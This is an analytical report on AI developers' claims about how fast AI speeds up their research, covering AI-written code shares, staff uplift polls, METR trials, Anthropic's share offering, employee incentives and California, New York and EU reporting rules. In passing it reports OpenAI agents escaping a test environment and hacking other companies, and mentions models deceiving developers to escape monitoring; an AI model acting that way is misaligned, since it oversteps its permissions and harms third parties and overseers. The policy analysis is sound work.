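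The table lists seven statements that Anthropic made outside of filings in this period. Three of them, on June 5, November 9 and November 19, came within two weeks of a financing step. If the dates were random and independent, three or more would fall that close about 43% of the time. At least five would have to fall that close for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

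Even this calculation overstates the evidence for strategic timing, because it includes claims made after a sale and because prominent claims near a big deal are easier to remember than obscure ones in a quiet month. The result also depends on which events count as financing steps. Adding the August investor briefings would put the August 14 risk report near a financing step too, but it would also raise the share of all days that fall near one.

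A better test would have four steps:

1. Researchers collect every public statement a developer makes about its research speed, including vague and unflattering ones, and rate how strong each is without looking at financing dates.
2. They choose a window in advance, such as the 30 days before investors agree on a price.
3. They shift the whole financing calendar by a random number of days, thousands of times, and count how often strong claims fall in the window as frequently as they really did.
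4. They compare model releases near a sale with other releases, because developers publish system cards with new models and a successful model may itself attract investors.

Google DeepMind would be a useful comparison because Alphabet can fund its research from profits, so it doesn't need to time claims for a funding round. OpenAI, which Parekh expects to go public next year, offers an even better opportunity because researchers could set the rules of the test before they know what the company will say.

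### What happened before other share sales

Studies of already listed companies suggest that some promote themselves before selling new shares. Lang and Lundholm's *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (2000) compared companies that issued shares with similar companies that did not. The issuers began disclosing much more about six months before the offering, especially in the kinds of statements that managers controlled most.

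Share prices rose before the offering both for companies that sharply increased their disclosure and for those that kept it steady. When the companies announced the sale, shares of those that had increased disclosure fell much further and continued to do badly afterward, while the steady disclosers had no unusual losses after the announcement. Investors apparently believed some of the hype at first and corrected themselves later.

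More disclosure can also help investors. *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (Shroff, Sun and colleagues, 2013) examined the SEC's 2005 reform, which gave listed companies more freedom to speak before an offering. Companies then disclosed more, and the additional disclosure was associated with a lower cost of raising capital. That supports Atkins's case for looser rules, although a first offering is different because buyers have no market price or long public record to compare with the company's statements.

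These studies compare each company with its own earlier behavior and with other companies. A six-month window before Anthropic's pricing would include every claim it made from June onward, so a claim's closeness to the offering would prove nothing by itself. A more informative test is whether Anthropic said more, or gave higher figures, than it would have without an offering.

The claims and the financing dates are close together, but there is no good evidence so far that Anthropic timed its claims strategically. In August, while investor briefings were under way, it published a phrase that understated its private estimate. Its November statements followed the filing's timetable, and it made its most dramatic comparison after setting the price. There is too little evidence on OpenAI to judge either way.

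Under the rules Linklaters describes, Anthropic had to publish its earlier drafts along with its prospectus, so anyone can compare how it described research acceleration in June and in October. The SEC will also release its correspondence with the company, no earlier than mid-December. If SEC staff asked for the added warnings, they largely set the timing. If Anthropic volunteered or resisted them, that would be better evidence of its motives than the number of days between a claim and a sale.

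## Executives' claims about the share of code written by AI

The share of code written by AI is probably the speedup claim executives make most often. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, brought the claim to a wide audience on an earnings call in October 2024, and other companies soon gave their own figures.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2024 | Pichai, Alphabet earnings call | AI generates "more than a quarter of all new code" at Google, and engineers review and accept it |
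| January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Joe Rogan's podcast | Meta will probably have an AI that works as a mid-level engineer in 2025 |
| April 24, 2025 | Pichai, Alphabet earnings call | "Well over 30%" of code checked in involves accepted AI suggestions |
| April 29, 2025 | Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Meta's LlamaCon conference | "Maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in Microsoft's repositories |
| April 29, 2025 | Zuckerberg, same conversation | AI will do perhaps half of development within the next year |
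| September 2025 | Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, post on X | About 40% of daily code, with a goal of more than 50% by October |
| February 2026 | Alphabet earnings call | About 50% of code |

These claims differ in kind. Zuckerberg made forecasts, while Nadella gave a rough guess on stage and added that AI did better in some programming languages than in others. Pichai's first two statements may describe different quantities, since code can "involve" an accepted suggestion without AI having written most of it.

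### Amodei's forecast and how it turned out

The best-known forecast came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. On March 10, 2025, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, it might be writing "essentially all of the code", although programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

The prediction's first deadline passed in September 2025. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference that October, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* adds that the 90% figure applied to most of Anthropic's teams, and that Amodei described teams as roughly ten times more productive. But in March he had said "the code", without limiting it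 to his own company. Google's share was between 30% and 50% at the time, so the prediction was wrong as a forecast about software in general.

Anthropic's own claims then went higher. On January 14, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported the company's figure of over 90%. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as saying the share across the company was "pretty much 100%". Cherny had submitted 22 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude.

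In early June, however, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share lower, at more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. According to a footnote, the 90% that Anthropic's leaders had quoted included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covered only lines merged to production. The 80% figure may be too low, because Anthropic's attribution system has gaps and some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other automatic tools rather than from people.

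Amodei's forecast for Anthropic was about right on the looser count. On the stricter count, Anthropic reported only "more than 80%" fourteen months after the forecast. His prediction of "essentially all" code by March 2026 is harder to defend, even for Anthropic's own code, unless automatic tools wrote nearly all the remaining lines. At Davos in January 2026, he made a stronger forecast, that AI might handle most or all of software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest.

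The most recent figures come from an amended version of Anthropic's prospectus. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), it states that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. LeMagIT's headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), changed the first claim to one about "Claude's code", which sounds more like a model building itself than a company writing software of all kinds.

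### What counts as code

Companies differ in what they credit to AI and in what they count as code. In June 2024, Google's researchers reported on the company's research blog that AI's share was about 50%. They divided the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones engineers typed, leaving out pasted text. Four months later, Pichai put the share at "more than a quarter". AI's share of the work probably hadn't fallen that much in four months, so Google must have changed what it counted.

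The choice of what to count can affect the reported share more than a year of technical progress. Suppose a team merges ten changes in a week, totaling 10,000 lines. An AI agent writes two of the changes by itself, totaling 6,000 lines. Engineers write five changes totaling 3,000 lines, with half of those lines accepted from AI suggestions, and write the other three, totaling 1,000 lines, by hand. The team also produces 20,000 lines of scripts and experiments that it never merges, and AI writes 19,000 of those.

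| What the team counts | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Changes written entirely by AI | 2 / 10 | 20% |
| Text accepted in the editor, out of text typed or accepted | 1,500 / 4,000 | 38% |
| Changes containing any AI code | 7 / 10 | 70% |
| Lines merged | 7,500 / 10,000 | 75% |
| All lines, merged or not | 26,500 / 30,000 | 88% |

Executives can truthfully quote different figures for AI's share of code, depending on what they count. Counting lines raises the share if AI writes longer code for the same function. Counting all code, including throwaway scripts, raises it further because people rarely write those scripts by hand anymore. Counting text when an engineer accepts it can credit AI with lines that the engineer rewrites ten minutes later. The "contributions" in the prospectus could be lines or changes, so part of the rise from 80% in May to 90% in September may come from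 a change in definition.

Code per engineer has similar problems. Anthropic's June essay uses two baselines for the eightfold figure, 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 alone in another. Output was flat through 2024 and started climbing in 2025, so including 2025 raises the baseline. The essay also refers to the "typical engineer", but Kwa's analysis on LessWrong points out that the eightfold figure is an average across contributors. A few people running many agents could account for much of the increase. A contributor is anyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so the average also changes when salespeople start coding or occasional contributors stop.

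### Why free code does not make research free

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every result still needs the same mix of coding and other work. If AI makes coding *s* times as fast but doesn't speed up the other work, a job that took 1 day takes 0.5 + 0.5/*s* days. Even if coding took no time, the job would still take half a day, so output can at most double. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

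| Coding's share of the work | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding 45 times as fast | Coding free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 2.91 | 3.75 | 4.00 |

Once coding is eight times as fast, further gains in coding speed hardly matter unless coding was most of the job. Anthropic cites the same law and reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. The company also has more ideas and tools than it can pursue. A manager of its Claude Code team said that "coding is no longer the bottleneck" (quoted in Richmond, 2026, *Anthropic Technical Expert*).

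But Anthropic's data don't fit the simplest version of this argument. If every result needed a fixed amount of code, engineers who produced twice as many results would merge only twice as much code, not eight times as much. Kwa makes this point and concludes that people at Anthropic must be using more code per result. They might run five variants of an experiment instead of one, or build a tool to save an hour of analysis. This extra code has some value, but less per line than the code people would have written anyway.

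This is why Kwa gets an uplift of about 2.8 from the eightfold rise, above the ceiling of 2. Kwa assumes that AI does nothing for the non-coding half of the job, which makes the estimate too low because AI also helps with reading, analysis and planning. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is as useful and as compact as it was before 2025, and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. These two assumptions probably make the estimate too high. Kwa says that people at METR generate a lot of barely useful code they would never write by hand, and coding with an agent may be more fun than the alternatives. Much of Anthropic's new code may also go into products, which would raise code per engineer without speeding up research. Kwa thinks an uplift below 2 is possible but would require large errors of this kind.

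The 45-fold figure is much less informative than the eightfold one. With the eightfold figure, Kwa's estimate of the uplift barely depends on how easily code can replace other work. With the 45-fold figure, the same equations and range of substitutability give an uplift from 3.7 to 12.2. Using Greenblatt's weights on labor and compute, R&D would then run about 2 to 4 times as fast. The 3.7 uplift requires engineers to produce code 550 times as fast for each hour they spend on it. That would have been absurd for a person typing code, but less so for one supervising a large group of agents.

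If Anthropic counted the same way both times, code per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters of 2026. No published estimate of its research pace rose nearly as much. Either most of the new code was worth little, or other parts of research were already limiting progress.

### Who leads the work

On September 17 Anthropic published a measure that comes closer to capturing the work that code counts leave out. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any part of it. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

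In August Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code but leading only about 26% of its research and development. The 26% figure has an advantage over the code share because it still has room to rise, and it also separates directing the work from doing it. However, Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models, and judging who led a project is much more subjective than counting lines of code.

The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If it refers to shares of human working time, and that part of the work came to need no people, output would rise to at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times its current level, with everything else unchanged. The effect could be much larger because Claude helps with most of the remaining work too, or smaller if people spend much of the time they save checking what Claude did.

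### Twelve times faster at a desk

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains in their own work than any estimate of the gain in the company's research pace, and the gains they report have risen quickly. In the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, from November 2025, heavy users of Claude reported a median uplift of about 2x. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median was around 4x with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. By October, according to Brinsa, staff in informal Slack emoji polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

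The three polls had different respondents and probably different questions, so they don't form a reliable trend. The March poll was the most careful because it covered only projects that people would have worked on without AI, which excludes low-value work they do only because AI makes it easy. Even so, Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower. The October figure is an average, which a few very high answers can raise. If seven people in ten vote for 5 times and three vote for 28, the average is about 12 but the typical answer is 5. Slack also shows everyone how their colleagues voted.

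METR put Anthropic's rate-of-progress multiple at about 2 and treated the October polls as very loose evidence. That multiple and the staff's uplift estimate of 12 could still both be right, since Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of progress requires an uplift close to 12. Under Greenblatt's formula, however, an uplift of 12 would make research 3.9 times as fast. If that formula is right, the staff are probably overestimating their uplift.

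Company surveys can also contain more ordinary errors. When METR reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

### What METR's trials found

METR's first developer trial is the main reason to distrust such self-reports. AI made the developers about 20% slower, although they thought it had made them faster. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. The trial used tools from early 2025, and many of the developers were new to the editor they used, so the result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's usefulness.

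METR's study remains a useful warning about counting code. Kwa reports that, for the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI, changes contained about 1.83 times as many lines when METR allowed AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Combined with the 20% slowdown, that is about 1.5 times as many lines per hour. A company that judged its progress by lines of code would have announced a large gain even though the tools were slowing its developers down.

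METR's follow-up lost developers who refused to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which Becker and colleagues believe also changed who took part. Some participants ran several agents at once, so METR could no longer tell how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concluded that newer models "cause material acceleration", probably more than the raw data suggested, because some developers had withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

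A newer study design avoids asking anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The speedup over having no AI should be larger, since both groups used AI. But the pilot used a single task with a clear score, the kind of work on which AI already does best.

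### Why companies publish this number

A company with several audiences benefits from announcing what share of its code AI writes. Investors and customers hear that the technology works well enough for its own makers to rely on it. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell coding tools, so the claim also advertises their products. Rivals learn almost nothing about the company's methods, and few would change their plans because a competitor's engineers use AI. Regulators have little to act on, since no current law depends on whether AI or a person wrote the code. In the payoff formula, *I* rises while *R* and *G* hardly change.

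A high share of AI-written code can accompany a modest speedup. The August risk report put the speedup below a factor of 2 but also credited Claude with a "large majority" of merged production code, Benzinga reported. The claim about code sounds more dramatic, but only the speedup was relevant to Anthropic's safety threshold.

Executives may also cite the share of code written by AI because code is easy to count. Software companies already record every change and its author, and coding agents can automatically label the changes they make. Research progress is harder to measure. A METR team spent eleven weeks on it and still ended up with a wide range. An executive answering a question on stage is likely to cite a number the company already tracks. Google's researchers had published a figure for AI's share of code months before Pichai cited one to investors. Coinbase publishes the same kind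 of figure, even though it doesn't compete to build frontier models and has no AI safety threshold to worry about.

I think ease of counting explains most of the early claims.

The audience-based explanation only partly fits Anthropic's more recent conduct. If the company had chosen the code share because it keeps regulators calm, it probably would not have used that figure to introduce a warning. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* says the June essay was mainly about AI that can design and train its own successor. Anthropic also later published the 26% estimate, which is harder to produce and more likely to worry officials.

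The two explanations predict different disclosures once the share of AI-written code nears 100% and stops impressing anyone. A company that publishes whatever is easy to count should keep reporting the share, even in a quarter when it falls, while one that chooses numbers for their effect should switch to a measure without a ceiling. Anthropic's prospectus gave both kinds of figure, the 90% share and the 45-fold rise, so its next few reports to shareholders will reveal more about which explanation is right than the prospectus did. A law that used the share as a trigger would be a sharper test, because the share would still be easy to count but would have legal consequences.

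## Employees and recruits as readers of the claim

A developer's employees and potential recruits also read its speedup claims. To them, a high figure could suggest that the company has strong tools and a lead over its rivals, which would make it a good place to work, or that it may soon need fewer researchers.

Employees' shares and salaries affect whether they care more about what a speedup claim implies for their shares or for their jobs. Suppose a claim convinces employees that their shares will gain 50% in value but that their jobs will last 4 more years instead of 10. A senior researcher with $20 million in shares and a salary of $1 million gains $10 million and loses $6 million in pay. A new engineer with $500,000 in shares and a salary of $300,000 gains $250,000 and loses $1.8 million. In this example, employees come out ahead if their shares are worth more than 12 years' pay.

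Recruits face a different choice, because turning down the job won't stop automation. If the new engineer expects AI to shorten careers at every company, they expect to lose the $1.8 million whether or not they take the job, and the shares are a reason to accept. An alarming claim can therefore help a company hire people even if it makes them gloomier about their careers.

### Which staff worry, and about what

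For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average they thought Claude made them 50% more productive, but many were unsure about their careers. One described coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job". A senior engineer said they would have worried more about losing skills earlier in their career. Another employee worried about junior developers but thought they might also be the most eager to adopt new technology. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, so these remarks don't show how common each view is.

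Larger surveys and hiring data suggest that junior workers have more to fear. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), early-career users of Claude worried more than others about losing their jobs to AI, as did users who reported the largest speedups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that US employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. Neither result is specific to companies that develop AI, which may hire differently.

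AI developers use junior staff as a benchmark for automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that Anthropic has asked its staff whether a model "could completely automate a junior ML researcher". Senior researchers seem safer for now. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. OpenAI has since released a newer model, so this advantage may not last.

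Many researchers worry more about safety than about their jobs. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, while only six raised the loss of jobs or human relevance. The interviewers asked about risk, which probably encouraged answers about safety, and 157 of the 182 people they invited did not take part.

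For safety staff, a high speedup figure means less time to solve problems but better tools for solving them. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan, that its models increasingly perform the company's research, "including our safety research", and that misbehaving models could undermine that work. Safety staff who use these models therefore also have to check them.

Employees with large shareholdings have the most to gain from a high figure. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in shares at the offering price, an average of $44 million each. If that total includes the seven co-founders, at about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million. By the 12-year rule above, an employee with that much would gain overall from a high figure unless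 their salary exceeded about $1.5 million. Holdings varied widely, with at least 400 early hires having $100 million or more.

### How staff limit exaggeration

Employees can compare a public claim with what they see at work, but outsiders mostly can't because the best evidence, such as internal productivity data and records of code changes, is proprietary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point and adds that much of the public evidence comes from lab researchers who have an incentive to emphasize AI's contribution.

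But each employee sees only part of the company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. If one of ten equal teams used 20 and the other nine averaged 4.1, that figure would be correct, but most staff would think it too high.

Suppose a company gains 10 from an exaggerated claim but loses 40 if an employee publicly contradicts it. Exaggerating then benefits the company on average only if the chance of a contradiction is below 25%. If each employee who knows the truth has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of speaking up, the chance of a contradiction depends on how many employees know. The numbers of people in the table are illustrative.

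| Exaggerated claim | Employees who know the truth | Chance that at least one speaks up | Does exaggerating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 3,000 | 95% | No |
| Productivity uplift in research | 300 | 26% | Barely not |
| Rate-of-progress multiple | 20 | 2% | Yes |

Staff are therefore a good check on claims about everyday work but a poor one on the rate-of-progress multiple, which is the figure most relevant to Anthropic's safety threshold. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, so even people with access to the data may not feel sure enough to contradict their employer.

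Employees also have less reason to correct an overstatement than an understatement. Those with shares could lose money by correcting an overstatement, and safety staff may think the overstatement helps the case for caution. An understatement can hold down the share price and hide a risk, so both groups have a reason to object. But when Anthropic arguably understated its speed in August, METR, rather than staff, made the public correction. METR's later interviews let staff share what they knew without contradicting their employer in public.

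Company surveys are a weaker channel. Anthropic acknowledged that its 2025 survey was not anonymous and that staff may have overstated Claude's benefits.

### Why secrecy is hard to keep

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Three of the people Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that AI companies could keep an advantage for long, citing staff moves, espionage and the chance that rivals would make the same discoveries. A departing researcher can remember a speedup figure without copying any files, so confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce.

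In the entry game, an incumbent with good news preferred silence unless its rival had more than about an 87% chance of finding out anyway. Suppose each informed researcher who joins the rival has a 20% chance of passing on the news. After five such moves, the rival has a 67% chance of knowing, and the incumbent still prefers silence. After ten, the chance is 89%, and the incumbent does better by telling investors too. A company that loses many senior researchers to its rivals therefore has little to gain by hiding its speed, although it may still be able to protect methods that are too complicated for one person to remember.

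### The July 2026 letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research" and that AI capabilities might then advance too fast for people to understand or control. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

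The AI staff who asked the US for a way to pace AI did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A policy expert who had talked to many of them said they wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They numbered 1,134 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026).

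Some signatories of the employee open letter described acceleration they had seen themselves. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, wrote that the recent pace "has been a shock". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wished they were harder. But the letter contains no speedup figure, and most of it concerns what might happen next. It also appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, so alarm about that incident probably added signatures.

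The letter had support from management. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic said it supported the petition and cited its own research on self-improving AI. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" acceleration might be high enough that the world would need to pace AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had discussed this need with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

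This support makes the letter weaker evidence of what staff would say on their own, because employees take little risk by signing a statement that their chief executive has signed. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind unit. Anthropic's staff may have seen more acceleration or felt safer signing. Its hiring may also favor people who worry about AI risk.

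A joint letter also avoids some of the drawbacks of a company's own claim. Rivals can't learn from it which developer is fastest, so it adds little to *R*. Because it calls for tools to pace the whole frontier, one company is less likely to bear the regulatory burden, *G*, alone.

### Competition for a small pool of researchers

AI companies have paid very large sums for researchers while predicting that AI will do more of the research. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees the company was making such offers only for a few senior roles. The New York Times later reported that Meta had hired a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, for about $250 million over four years.

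High pay and automation are compatible if AI replaces junior work but makes the ability to direct research well more valuable. A researcher who can choose the right experiments is worth more to a company with thousands of agents to run them. Companies may also pay more because they expect a short period in which a small lead matters a great deal, even if they expect to need fewer researchers afterward.

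A speedup claim can help a developer recruit, because it suggests that new staff will get more done and makes an offer of shares look more valuable. But a recruit who accepts shares in place of cash is effectively an investor, and loses out if an exaggerated claim has already raised the price. OpenAI's goal of building an automated research intern could attract a senior researcher who wants to work on it and put off a student who wants an internship. Start-ups that promise to automate AI research compete for some of the same people.

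There is little evidence that such claims attract recruits. *All at One Company* describes how Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic published its eightfold figure for code in June, so that figure can't have persuaded him unless he heard it privately. Participants in the study by Field and colleagues said "deep believers" often leave universities for the leading labs. If so, claims of fast progress may mainly attract people who already expect it, and a staff of believers is less likely to notice when a claim is too high.

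Anthropic's employees receive a special class of shares that can vote only on certain matters, according to the prospectus, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. One part of his commentary on the filing is titled "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", which is similar to a slogan OpenAI's staff used in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back. Employees' power to check a claim depends partly on being able to make threats like this, so it will probably weaken as AI takes over more of their work.

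The stock market listing may also change how Anthropic's staff behave. They could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raised the possibility that many will leave. Employees have less to lose by criticizing the company once they have sold shares, and any who join rivals bring what they know about its pace.

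### Legal protection for staff who correct a claim

Equity can keep people from criticizing a company even after they leave it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it and could cancel their vested equity if they refused. It dropped these terms after Vox reported them.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Reporting an exaggerated speedup would rarely be protected, but reporting an understated one could be if it misled the public about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance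 with its own safety framework. The protections don't cover many of the engineers best placed to notice a false figure, because those engineers have no responsibility for safety incidents.

Securities law is more useful against exaggeration. Employees who believe their company has misled investors can report it to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. SEC rules prohibit companies from using confidentiality agreements to block such reports. Since Anthropic's listing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects its employees if they report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor.

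Neither SB 53 nor these securities laws generally protect an employee who only posts the correct figure online. The protections cover reports to officials and managers, so investors and recruits who believed the original claim may not hear of the correction unless an agency takes public action.

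## Telling regulators in confidence

A public speedup claim reaches rivals and regulators at the same time. A developer that can tell regulators in confidence can inform them without helping its rivals, so it has one less reason to stay silent.

Suppose a developer's true speedup is 2. If the developer discloses nothing, the regulator assumes 3 and imposes duties that reduce the developer's payoff by 6. Proving that the figure is 2 cuts this loss to 3, but publishing the proof would also lose the developer 5 to rivals. Compared with staying silent, the developer is therefore 2 worse off if it publishes and 3 better off if it tells the regulator in confidence. Telling the regulator is still better than silence on average if the chance of a leak to rivals is below 60%.

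Confidentiality does not protect a developer from burdens that the regulator itself imposes. If a regulator that heard nothing assumed a speedup of 1 and imposed no duties, the developer would lose 3 by telling it the truth, even in confidence. Few developers would then volunteer the information. This is a good argument for compulsory reporting, which California and New York have chosen for some risks.

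### What California and New York require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from models they use internally and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Faster research is not on this list, so it belongs in a summary only if the developer's own assessment links it to one of these outcomes.

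The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law doesn't mention the summaries among the documents they may share, so the summaries might never leave the office. SB 53's redaction rules cover only documents that developers publish, but developers have little need to redact the summaries, since they write them and don't have to attach the full assessments.

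Developers must report incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Most categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. They cover catastrophes that have happened, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

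This definition left out the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked other companies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply. A doubling of research speed certainly falls outside incident rules that don't cover a hack by an internal model.

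New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 closely but gives officials more control. A developer needs the state's agreement to report less often than every three months. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts once the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred.

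New York's new oversight office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. Both are exempt from the state's public-records law, even after the office shares them. The office can also add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so it could require a speedup figure without new legislation.

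### Reports to the AI Office and to the SEC

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. They provide their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each covered model, normally by the time they release the model in the EU. They may redact these documents only if national security law requires it. They report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public sees at most summaries, from which developers may remove sensitive commercial information.

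The AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets. EU rules on access to documents also protect commercial interests, but they allow release when an overriding public interest requires it, so the protection is less absolute than the exemptions in California and New York.

The Code comes closer than the American laws to requiring a speedup figure. Signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached. A developer whose research accelerates should make that date earlier, but the AI Office would not necessarily learn why the date changed. Because model reports are due at release, the office may also learn late about a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

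A company planning a share offering can submit a draft prospectus to the SEC in confidence. SEC staff comment on the draft and can ask for documents that support its claims, and the company may later ask for those documents back. The drafts become public if the offering goes ahead, but stay private if the company abandons it before filing publicly. SEC staff check whether investors are getting the information they need, but no rule requires a prospectus to state a research speedup.

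| Channel | What the developer submits | When | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal use | Summary of risk assessments | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | No other recipient listed |
| SB 53, incidents | Short report | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies |
| RAISE Act, internal use | Summary of risk assessments | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Other government bodies |
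| RAISE Act, incidents | Short report | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Other government bodies |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | 5 business days; by release; 2 to 15 days | The public, in summary, for frameworks and model reports |
| SEC draft review | Draft prospectus | Before the public filing | Everyone, once the offering goes ahead |

None of these channels requires a speedup figure. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the state laws are an inspiration for a possible federal bill. A federal law that copied SB 53's reporting rules would not require a speedup figure either.

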